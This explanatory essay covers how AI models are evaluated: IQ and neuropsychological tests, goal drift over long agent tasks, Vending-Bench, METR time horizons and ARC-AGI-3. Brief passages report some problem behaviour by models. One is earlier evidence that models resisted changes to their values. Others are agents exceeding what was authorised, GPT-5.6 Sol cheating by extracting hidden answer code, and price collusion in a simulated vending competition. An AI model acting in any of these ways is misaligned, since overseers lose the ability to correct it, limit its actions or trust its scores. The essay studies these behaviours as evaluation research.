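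Sherif Abdelkarim and colleagues gave 18 models a 1996 IQ test and published their results in *Computers in Human Behavior: Artificial Humans*. Petrova (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* that the test had 14 kinds of question. Some were verbal, such as finding synonyms, some were numerical, and others involved rotating shapes or completing a visual pattern.

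The largest models had overall scores equivalent to human IQs of 111 to 131. The best models reached about 125 on text questions but only about 103 on visual ones, so the midpoint of 114 doesn't describe either result. A score of 125 is higher than about 95% of people's scores, and 103 is higher than about 58%.

The models did much worse on some sections than one would expect from a score of 103. Every model scored zero on counting shapes hidden in an overlapping pattern, and none got more than 20% of the missing-number puzzles right.

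Much of this evidence comes from older models, including GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing Chat. The numerical results are an especially poor guide to newer models. GPT-4 answered 53% of the numerical questions correctly and 79% of the verbal ones, but in the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues, the mathematics score rose from 4 points for GPT-4 to 10 for GPT-5. The visual processing score rose only from 0 to 4.

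Contamination could also explain part of the gap if the training data contained this 1996 test's written questions more often than its pictures.

Bing Chat's results are a reason to be cautious about any single IQ figure. Its creative, precise and balanced modes used the same underlying model with different hidden instructions. The creative mode reached an estimated IQ of up to 132, and the balanced mode did worst. Psychologists would worry about an IQ test if a person's score depended on being told to be creative.

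### The NeuroCognition tests

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Its benchmark, NeuroCognition, has three tests that psychologists use with people, each in text and picture form.

In Raven's Progressive Matrices, the solver sees a three-by-three grid with the last cell missing and has to work out the rules behind the rows and columns. The picture version uses geometric figures. In the text versions, each cell contains a string of characters, and a rule might be that the strings in a row have 3, 5 and 7 characters. Solvers choose from eight options, except in one text version, where they write the missing string themselves.

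The box-search task tests spatial working memory. The solver opens boxes one at a time to find a hidden token. Each time the solver finds it, the token moves to a box that has not yet held it, so there is no point in reopening a box where it has already been. The easy version has eight boxes, and the hard version has twelve boxes and two kinds of token at once. The score is:

share of tokens found × (1 − avoidable errors / valid guesses)

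A solver who finds 18 of 24 tokens and makes 20 avoidable errors in 100 guesses scores 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.6.

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the solver matches a card to one of four others by colour, shape or number. The solver is told whether each match is right, but not which of these is the rule. After five correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning. A solver who needs eight guesses to get five in a row scores 5/8 for that rule.

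Models do not remember earlier turns by themselves, so the researchers gave them a written record of their previous moves. They tested people both with and without such a record. The table gives average human scores, with a range where there was an easy and a hard version:

| Test | Text version | Picture version |
|---|---|---|
| Matrices, choosing the answer | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Matrices, writing the answer | 0.44 | not applicable |
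| Box search, with a record | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Card sorting, with a record | 0.83 to 0.86 | 0.81 to 0.86 |

People did about as well with words as with pictures in the box search and card sorting. They did much worse on the text matrices than on the picture matrices, but the two versions used different puzzles, and the picture score comes from an earlier study.

The models did better with text in all three tests, and the best of them matched or exceeded the human range on text. GPT-5 solved 54% of the text matrices when it chose the answer and 60.5% when it wrote the answer, well above the human averages. In the box search, GPT-5 scored 0.631 with pictures alone and 0.989 when text accompanied the pictures. People with a record of their moves scored 0.976 to 1.000 in that condition.

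Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people have trouble remembering the state of the boxes, while models have trouble working with information they already have. The conclusion about people fits their results. Their average score in the box search rose from 0.900 to 0.981 when they had a record, and all of them blamed forgetting for their errors.

GPT-5's result is harder to explain in this way. The model handled the same information almost perfectly as text, so it could evidently keep track of the boxes. It probably had trouble reading the pictures or connecting one with the next. The stronger models did mostly make tracking errors, such as reopening an empty box, and rarely chose boxes that did not exist. But a model that misread which box it had just opened would also make tracking errors.

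Results with pictures varied considerably between runs. Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.00 on the easy box search in all three runs, but it averaged 0.79 on the hard version, with a standard deviation of 0.24. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easy version, with a standard deviation of 0.38. Someone who saw only one run might have judged the same model competent or hopeless, depending on the run.

The models did best on card sorting, and several reached the human range even with pictures. Most of the weaker models' failures came after they had found the right rule, when they stopped following it or went back to a rule that earlier feedback had excluded.

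The human comparison uses very few people. Eleven adults aged 18 to 29 did the box search and card sorting, and nine aged 18 to 31 did the text matrices. Many had some experience with such tests. The usual human baseline also came from sessions in which people had no record, while the models always had one. In the box search, people who had a record scored so close to full marks that no model could have beaten them by much.

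The researchers also compared NeuroCognition with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. The overall NeuroCognition score correlated with this average at 0.86, but the picture matrices correlated with it at only 0.09, so the average barely predicted how a model would do on them. The study covered so few models that the true correlation could be considerably higher, but these results don't justify a buyer skipping a visual test when a model's general scores are good.

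### Human norms and machine scores

An IQ score ranks a test-taker against a sample of people. A model's rank may not mean the same thing as a person's, because the same question can require different things of each.

Repeating a list of digits, for example, is difficult for people because they can hold only a few items in mind. A model has the whole list in its input and can copy it. A perfect score on a digit span test would put the model above nearly everyone in the human sample, but it would not show that the model has whatever makes the test a useful measure in people.

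When psychologists compare groups of people, they check whether a test measures the same thing in each group. A test has measurement invariance if people with the same ability have the same expected score on each question, whichever group they belong to. If one group finds the other's easy questions hard and its hard questions easy, the test is probably not measuring the same thing in both.

NeuroCognition allows a rough check of this kind. Its human participants largely agreed on which versions of the box search and card sorting were harder, with a typical correlation of 0.79 between two people's rankings. GPT-5's ranking correlated with the human one at 0.72 and Gemini 3 Pro's at 0.79, similar to the correlation between two people. The correlation was near zero or negative for the other eight models, so human norms would be misleading for them even if their average scores matched people's.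 The objection is weaker for the two best models, though ten test versions are a small basis for a ranking.

In *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Reddy (2025) calls the use of human intelligence tests on models a category error. In one example, a model correctly names Paris as the capital of France but gets no marks because it answers in a full sentence and the scoring requires an exact match.

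The problem is real, but Reddy's results do not illustrate it. On the knowledge questions, every model scored 100% by exact matching but 25% to 62% when a model acted as judge. Exact matching is the stricter method in the Paris example, so it should have produced the lower scores. A scoring error seems a more likely explanation than a deep incompatibility between human tests and machines.

An evaluator can avoid the conversion to IQ by reporting how many tasks each model completes and testing people under the same conditions.

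## Keeping a goal over a long task

Some of the weaker models in the card-sorting test found the right rule and then stopped following it. An agent, a model that uses tools over many steps, can lose track of its goal in a similar way. A list of separate questions cannot reveal this, because each question ends before it could happen. Quattrociocchi and colleagues go further and claim that current models lack persistent goals, meaning aims that keep guiding behaviour over many steps despite distraction and interruption. Whether they are right depends partly on what counts as having a goal.

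### Four meanings of having a goal

Suppose a shop owner tells an agent to keep an online shop profitable for a year. Someone might say that the agent has this goal for any of four reasons:

1. The instruction is still in the text that the model receives.
2. The agent's actions still serve the instruction after a distraction, such as a series of angry emails.
3. The agent takes up the goal again after somebody closes the session and starts a new one.
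4. The agent set the goal itself.

An agent can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. A person who goes out for milk, meets a friend and comes home without it can still say what they went out for. An agent can also have the instruction in its input while pursuing a different goal. Even if a daily reminder brings the goal into every new session, the agent may ignore it.

Most experiments test whether an agent's actions still serve someone else's instruction. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied only goals of this kind. They mention earlier evidence that models sometimes try to prevent changes to their values without being told to, which suggests that training can also give a model aims. For most jobs, aims of that second kind matter less. An employee who keeps a shop profitable because the owner asked has a persistent goal without having chosen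 it.

### Where the goal is between calls

A model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. Each time the harness calls the model, it reads the text it receives, writes a continuation, and keeps nothing afterwards. A chatbot seems to remember a conversation because the software resends the earlier messages with each new one.

This works until the record is longer than the model can take in at once. In Vending-Bench 2, a test in which an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year, the model writes 60 to 100 million tokens per run. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, it can take in only 69,000 tokens at a time, about a thousandth of what it writes. The harness removes older messages automatically, so the agent needs other ways to keep track of an unpaid order or a supplier's promise.

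An agent can write notes to a file and read them later. The harness can also prompt the model to summarise old messages, then replace them with the summary. Other information survives as stored state that the agent can inspect, such as a bank balance or a half-finished program on a disk.

Notes, summaries and unfinished work can all fail to keep an agent on its goal. A note is useless if the agent never opens it. A summary might include "find a cheaper supplier" but leave out "without breaking the current contract". A half-finished program shows what the agent has done, but not always why.

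Models rely on written text even within a single answer. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that when GPT-5.5 had to answer without writing out any reasoning, it succeeded half the time on questions that take people about three minutes. With written reasoning, models can record intermediate results and return to them.

### Whether the goal belongs to the model

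If an agent keeps its goal only because the harness gives it a note to reread, one could argue that the goal is in the note rather than in the agent. Deleting the note would end the project, and a different model could continue the project by reading the same note.

But people also store their aims outside their heads. Someone with a failing memory may depend on a diary to keep appointments, and hardly anyone would say that the aim of keeping them belongs to the diary. The diary does nothing until a person reads it and acts, just as a note does nothing until a model reads it and acts.

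Arike and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" to avoid the question of what a model wants. An observer taking this stance treats a system as having a goal if doing so helps to predict its behaviour. That prediction usually requires knowing both the model and the harness, so it seems most accurate to attribute the goal to both together.

Evaluators can still separate the effects of the model and the harness by changing one at a time. If they change the model and keep the harness and its records the same, any consistent difference in results comes from the model. Changing only the harness can also make a large difference. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 62.7% with another. A buyer who will use a different harness therefore can't assume that the agent will keep its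 goal as well as it did in the evaluation.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

Even an agent that never loses sight of its goal can fail by making a mistake on the way. Suppose that a task has n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is:

pⁿ

At 99% accuracy, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The number of steps that an agent can complete with a chance of success s is ln(s) / ln(p), which gives these lengths:

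| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Length with a 50% chance | Length with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

An agent that answers 99% of separate questions correctly would fail most 100-step tasks if it had the same accuracy on each step. Raising that accuracy to 99.9% looks negligible on a leaderboard, but it lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that tests of short tasks can make progress seem to slow down when it has not.

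The formula is too pessimistic if the agent can correct itself. Suppose it makes a mistake in 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes before they do harm. Only 0.1% of steps then contain a lasting mistake, and the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success rises from 69 steps to 693. Programmers catch mistakes in a similar way by running tests after every change. The agent cannot undo some mistakes, such as mistaken payments in Vending-Bench 2.

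The formula overestimates success if one mistake makes the next more likely. An agent that records the wrong stock level may order the wrong goods, set the wrong prices and then misread the resulting sales.

### Errors in a running sum

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models' accuracy stays constant over a long task. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers supplied the plan and all the necessary information, so the task measured only how reliably a model could carry out simple steps.

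The researchers first tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them write out their reasoning. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would have produced that result, so the model's first answers made it look far more reliable over a long task than it was.

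The models became less accurate as the task went on. This could have been because the text was getting longer or because it contained more of their own mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, varied how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Accuracy fell as the task got longer, even when every earlier answer was correct. This effect almost disappeared in models with more than 200 billion parameters. But even these models became less accurate when the record of earlier answers contained mistakes, and their accuracy fell further as the mistakes increased. Sinha and colleagues call this "self-conditioning". Their explanation is that models learn to produce likely continuations, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors. People, by contrast, usually get better at a repetitive task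 with practice.

Versions of Qwen3 that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when all the earlier answers were wrong. Their training may have taught them to pursue a correct answer more than a likely continuation. They also worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers.

Sinha and colleagues then gave leading models many words at once and looked for the longest list that each could add up with at least 80% accuracy:

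| Model, with written reasoning | Longest list |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 words |
| Grok 4 | 384 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words |

If the simple formula holds, GPT-5 was about 99.99% accurate per step and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 99.8%. A test of single additions would barely distinguish them, although GPT-5 could complete a list 18 times as long. Without written reasoning, the large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words.

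These results are for 2025 models on an artificial task. A model can divide a long sum into parts, which it can't do with a task where each step depends on the outcome of the last. Sinha and colleagues consider improvement on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. The task also gave the models no reason to pursue a different aim.

### Goal drift

Arike and colleagues measured "goal drift", an agent's tendency to move away from its original objective over time, by having models manage a simulated investment fund. They told each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. Each stock suited only one goal. The agents then received news stories and emails from investors and employees supporting the other goal, but none directly told them to change.

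The drift score was based on how much of the available money the agent invested in suitable stocks. If it invested 80% in them without pressure and 60% under pressure, its score was 0.2. A score of 0 meant no drift, and the maximum was 1.

When the prompt simply stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit. With the profit goal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9, while the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. The larger models were generally considered more capable, so someone choosing by reputation would have picked a model that drifted more.

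The drift was partly due to the instruction. It almost disappeared when the researchers added that profit was the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore emissions. An agent with only a brief instruction may reasonably reconsider when an investor complains, and the most effective messages did appeal to being helpful or avoiding harm.

In a harder version, the agent first had to make money until the fund reached a target, and then reduce emissions. The prompt described both phases from the beginning. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never put new money into the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. Most agents were worse at selling the wrong stocks they already had than at avoiding buying more of them.

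To find out why agents drifted, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with meaningless text of the same length. Agents then drifted much less, so distance from the original instruction was probably not the main cause. When the researchers instead filled the record with examples of the agent giving nonsensical replies, drift increased. This suggests that agents tend to repeat earlier patterns of behaviour, but most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

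*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. Under pressure alone, all of them showed almost no drift over 30 steps. Menon and colleagues then had the older GPT-4o mini run the fund until it had drifted for 30 steps, and gave a newer model the full record to continue from. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

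In longer takeover tests that also required a change of goal, most of the newer models correctly identified the new goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell the old stocks. These models would have got full marks on a written question about the goal, even though their portfolios still served the old goal.

An agent can also keep a goal for too long. In another test, Menon and colleagues rewrote the original prompt after 15 steps, changing the goal from profit to low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched. The rewrite removed the old instruction but left the record of the agent's own trades, and messages in the simulation also favoured profit.

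A short test of obedience predicted these results poorly. Menon and colleagues put one goal in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, and a contradictory goal in a user's message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B did next best but drifted in several of the long tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually followed the user but drifted less than Qwen3-235B in some of the long tests.

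The experiments used few runs, and a further test in a simulated emergency room suggested that the effect of an inherited record depends heavily on the setting. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) extends the work to programming and names the model's values, outside pressure and the accumulated record as likely influences on goal drift. If a model's values affect which instructions it abandons, goals it learned in training can compete with the goal in the prompt.

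Agents in 2026 also pursued assigned goals for many hours. Sometimes they went beyond what anyone had authorised, as OpenAI acknowledges of GPT-5.6 Sol in *GPT-6 Astra*. Early users at Latent.Space (2026), in a piece also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, report that GPT-6 Astra stayed coherent over billions of tokens in one thread. Their impression is informal, but together with the newer drift results, it makes it hard to defend a general claim that models lack persistent goals, at least for goals that people assign.

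### A year with a vending machine

A business test involves fewer direct attempts to change an agent's mind, but it requires thousands of connected decisions. When Backlund and Petersson (2025) introduced the first version of *Vending-Bench*, they noted that models had reached PhD level in many academic fields and outperformed most professional programmers in competitions. Yet models were not doing most remote office work. Backlund and Petersson suspected that models lacked long-term coherence, so they built a long task from very simple parts. Performance often deteriorated over long runs, even though the parts were far easier than the academic questions that similar models could answer.

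In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, the agent manages stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. The main score is an average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day and goes bankrupt after missing ten payments. If it did nothing, its money would run out after 250 days, so avoiding mistakes is not enough to survive the year.

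Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports another version, in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed against each other. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors but soon sold below it. Breaking this agreement does not necessarily mean the model lost track of its goal, because undercutting competitors can be a way to pursue profit.

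The final balance cannot show how well an agent kept its goal. Suppose two agents both finish with $5,000. One earned money steadily all year, while the other had $8,000 by July and then forgot to order stock. Their scores are equal, but only the first would be a safe choice for a second year. *AutoVend* (2026) makes the general point that final results reveal little about why agents succeed or fail, so it also examines operations at individual sites and changes in performance over time.

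### The time horizon

The best-known measure of how AI models perform on long tasks comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a human expert.

To calculate an agent's time horizon, METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5 this was about 2 hours 17 minutes.

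On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Under the independent-steps formula, it would have had roughly an even chance on every task of about that length. GPT-5's success evidently depended on the kind of task as well as the length.

By 2026 the leading models had become too capable for the tests, and METR warned that measurements of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update that November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, and at that rate it would grow tenfold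 in a year.

A model's horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes people, so a week-long horizon does not mean that the model works for a week. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people when they succeed. An agent can also run for much longer than its horizon. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez recalls Anthropic's claim in late 2025 that Claude could work on its own for more than 30 hours. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that autumn, had a 50% horizon of 1 hour 53 minutes.

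METR also does not count many short tasks as one long one, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks. A long task might instead involve repairing a complicated program, where each repair reveals another problem and the agent has to keep track of what it has already tried. This requires some persistence, but METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, without the competing demands that Arike and colleagues added. An agent could therefore have a long horizon and still be persuaded by an email to abandon its goal.

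The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for models as tasks taking 30 minutes. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

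METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's measured time horizon depended heavily on how evaluators treated its attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. An agent that cheats this way may keep pursuing a high score while abandoning the task its user intended.

Models also do better on clear tasks that can be checked automatically. The November update added work that requires judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but evaluators can check the answers to those problems.

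In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares benchmark estimates of how long a task models can complete with data from real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, models could complete tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The benchmark estimates were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. These ratios are uncertain because the benchmark estimates are extrapolations and the OpenAI figure includes Naam's own adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools.

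Some of the gap comes from how the human times are measured. METR's participants are new to each project, and an expert who already knows it might work up to ten times as fast. Even after a tenfold correction, the benchmark estimates would still be three to four times too long for the work inside these companies.

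## Choosing what to observe

METR's long tasks clearly specify what the agent has to produce. An examination question usually also includes every fact needed to answer it. A medical question, for instance, lists the patient's symptoms and test results, and the candidate only has to work out what is wrong. A doctor who meets the same patient must also decide what to ask and which tests to order. Choosing actions for the information they will yield is called active sensing, and a written examination hardly tests it.

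The difference can be large even when everything is in text. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) had models play 70 small games in which the player sees a short string of characters and types one character at a time. Nobody tells the player the rules or how to win. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, stepping over an underscore reverses the order in which the player must reach the goals.

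Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the 70 games. The researchers then gave it a short description of each game's rules and winning condition, without any advice on strategy, and it won 69. The model could evidently read the games and plan well enough to win nearly all of them, but it often failed to work out the rules without the description. Battleday and colleagues chose games near the limit of what models could do, so this result doesn't show how often the model fails in general. The comparison is still informative because the model played the same games both times.

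### Expected information gain

The value of an observation depends on how much uncertainty it removes. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If an agent gives each possible rule a probability p, its uncertainty is:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

If eight rules are equally likely, the agent's uncertainty is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The expected information gain of a test is the agent's current uncertainty minus its average uncertainty after seeing the result.

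Suppose that pressing a button would turn on a light under four of the eight rules. Whatever happens, four rules remain, which leaves 2 bits of uncertainty:

3 − 2 = 1 bit

Now suppose that touching a door would open it under only one rule. There is a 1 in 8 chance that the door opens and settles the matter, and a 7 in 8 chance that seven rules remain:

3 − (1/8 × 0 + 7/8 × log₂ 7) ≈ 0.54 bits

The button is the better test, although the door could give the answer at once. An agent that halves the possibilities with every test always identifies the rule in three tests, while one that checks one rule at a time needs 4.4 on average and sometimes seven. With 1,000 possible rules, halving takes about 10 tests and checking one by one takes about 500.

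The most informative action is not always the best one. For example, trying the door first might be sensible if opening it would also win the game. The calculation also uses the agent's own beliefs, so an agent that is certain of a rule expects to learn nothing from any test, even if the rule is wrong. And if it has never thought of the correct rule, it cannot choose a test with that rule in mind.

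### The games of ARC-AGI-3

The best-known test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games from ARC Prize, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 games, 25 of which are public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use up to five keys, an undo button and clicks on the grid. After each action the game shows the new grid and waits, so players can think for as long as they like.

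The model is told that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to submit an action. It has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable pictures such as keys or flowers. Players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and things that act with a purpose, so facts learned from books are little help. The first level of each game is easy and shows the basic rules, and later levels combine several mechanisms.

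ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco. About ten people attempted each game, once and without instructions, and the designers kept a game only if at least two people completed every level. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one.

The average person does much worse than that. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the results for the 25 public games add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players of one game solved it, but only 2 of 14 solved another. momom2, a forum commenter who read the whole paper, accuses the designers of arranging their measure so that people score highly. Keeping only games that some people can solve is a sensible way to look for a gap between people and models, but it makes the gap look larger than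 a neutral selection would.

### The action-efficiency score

ARC-AGI-3 measures how many actions an agent takes as well as whether it wins. This follows from Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, because an agent that tries everything may eventually win without having understood much. For each completed level, the score is:

level score = (h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the agent took, and h is the human baseline, the median number among people who completed the level. If people typically need 10 actions and the agent takes 100, it scores (10 / 100)², or 1%. An uncompleted level scores 0. Reasoning between actions doesn't affect the score.

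The maximum for one level is 115%, so that a lucky shortcut can't make up for failures elsewhere. (The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the text gives 115%.) The score for a whole game is a weighted average:

game score = Σ (l × level score) / Σ l

Each level's weight l is its number, so in a five-level game the last level counts for 5/15 and the first for 1/15. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. An agent that matches people on the first four levels and fails the fifth therefore gets 10/15, or 67%. The final result is the average over all games.

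An agent that scores 25% might have won every game while taking twice as many actions as people, or matched people on some levels and failed the rest. The score also depends on the baseline. ARC Prize first used the second-best player on each level, then switched to the median because one lucky choice could determine the earlier figure. Together with the higher maximum, this change raised scores by about half a percentage point.

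### From 0.50% to 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, no leading model reached 1%. The table shows the best verified scores since then on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize shows to models but does not publish:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
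| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The July result was a sudden jump. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model completed five public games that no model had beaten, though there was time to test it at only one level of reasoning effort.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra also beat the human baseline for efficiency. With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game, though it had expected a gap in efficiency to remain even after machines learned to win.

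That comparison leaves out the cost of running Astra. Astra needed less experience of the games than people did, but its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported in November that the newer Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Astra on several benchmarks, but it did not list an ARC-AGI-3 result. A later model could still improve on Astra's 62.7%, though there is almost no room for improvement with the Provider Adapter harness.

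### What each harness retains

Astra's two scores differ mainly because of memory. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes in its visible reply and loses its private reasoning after each action. If it works out why a wall moved but doesn't write down the reason, it may have to work it out again on the next turn.

The Provider Adapter harness carries the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. When the record gets too long, the provider's software compresses it (called compaction). On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens, probably because the model had to repeat less of its thinking.

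Astra's scores depended more on the harness's memory than on reasoning effort. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting, including "none". With the Standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. It scored higher there at "none" (35.2%) than at "low" (17.5%), possibly because a model without private reasoning writes more of its thinking in the reply, which the harness keeps.

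OpenAI had already complained about this effect in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes running GPT-5.6 Sol with retained reasoning and compaction. With these settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first. Its official score, which The Decoder gives as 7.8%, had puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved long-standing mathematical problems. ARC Prize replied that official tests leave out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair.

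A common harness is better for ranking models, so Astra's 62.7% is the figure to compare with Claude Opus 5's 30.16%. For comparing Astra with people, the Provider Adapter harness seems closer to human conditions, since the volunteers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

### How earlier models failed

The low ARC-AGI-3 scores of spring 2026 did not come from models failing to see what was happening in the games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded runs by two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. AI tools compared the models' written reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings.

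Most often, a model identified what an action did but not what the action was for. In one game, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a pattern in the corner of the screen. Claude Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the container by the fourth step and had observed another key pouring paint by the sixth, but it never combined the two facts into a plan. GPT-5.6 Sol later solved all six levels of the same game with retained reasoning, and eight of the eleven people who tried the game also finished it.

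The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to destroy bricks, and wasted actions on tests that made sense only in Breakout. A person might make the same mistake at first, so the important question is whether the player drops the idea when the game doesn't behave as expected.

Winning a level could reinforce a model's misunderstanding of the game. In another game, Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The level happened to be winnable despite this mistake. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept a version of its old theory and never recovered. Someone who saw only the first level would have concluded that it understood the game.

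ARC Prize found that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 tended to fail in opposite ways. Opus quickly settled on a theory and acted on it, even when the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, including some correct ones, but did not commit to them. In a game based on reflections, it identified the mirror effect, then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. Opus skipped tests that would have been informative because it had already settled on a theory, while GPT-5.5 made informative observations but ruled out too few theories.

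The evidence about GPT-5.5 is less direct. The model did not return its reasoning in the official test, so the analysis used separate runs that encouraged it to explain itself. Written explanations may also leave out some of what determines a model's choices. Still, GPT-5.5's runs are a good example of how little stating the right idea can help.

### Astra's notes

ARC-AGI-3 avoids language, yet Astra, the model that finally did well on it, wrote notes in a shorthand it developed for each game. One entry recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates and direction, and whether the player was carrying anything. Another listed, in order, how far to extend or retract each coloured arm. ARC Prize had seen other models develop shorthand, but found Astra's notes more exact and more compact.

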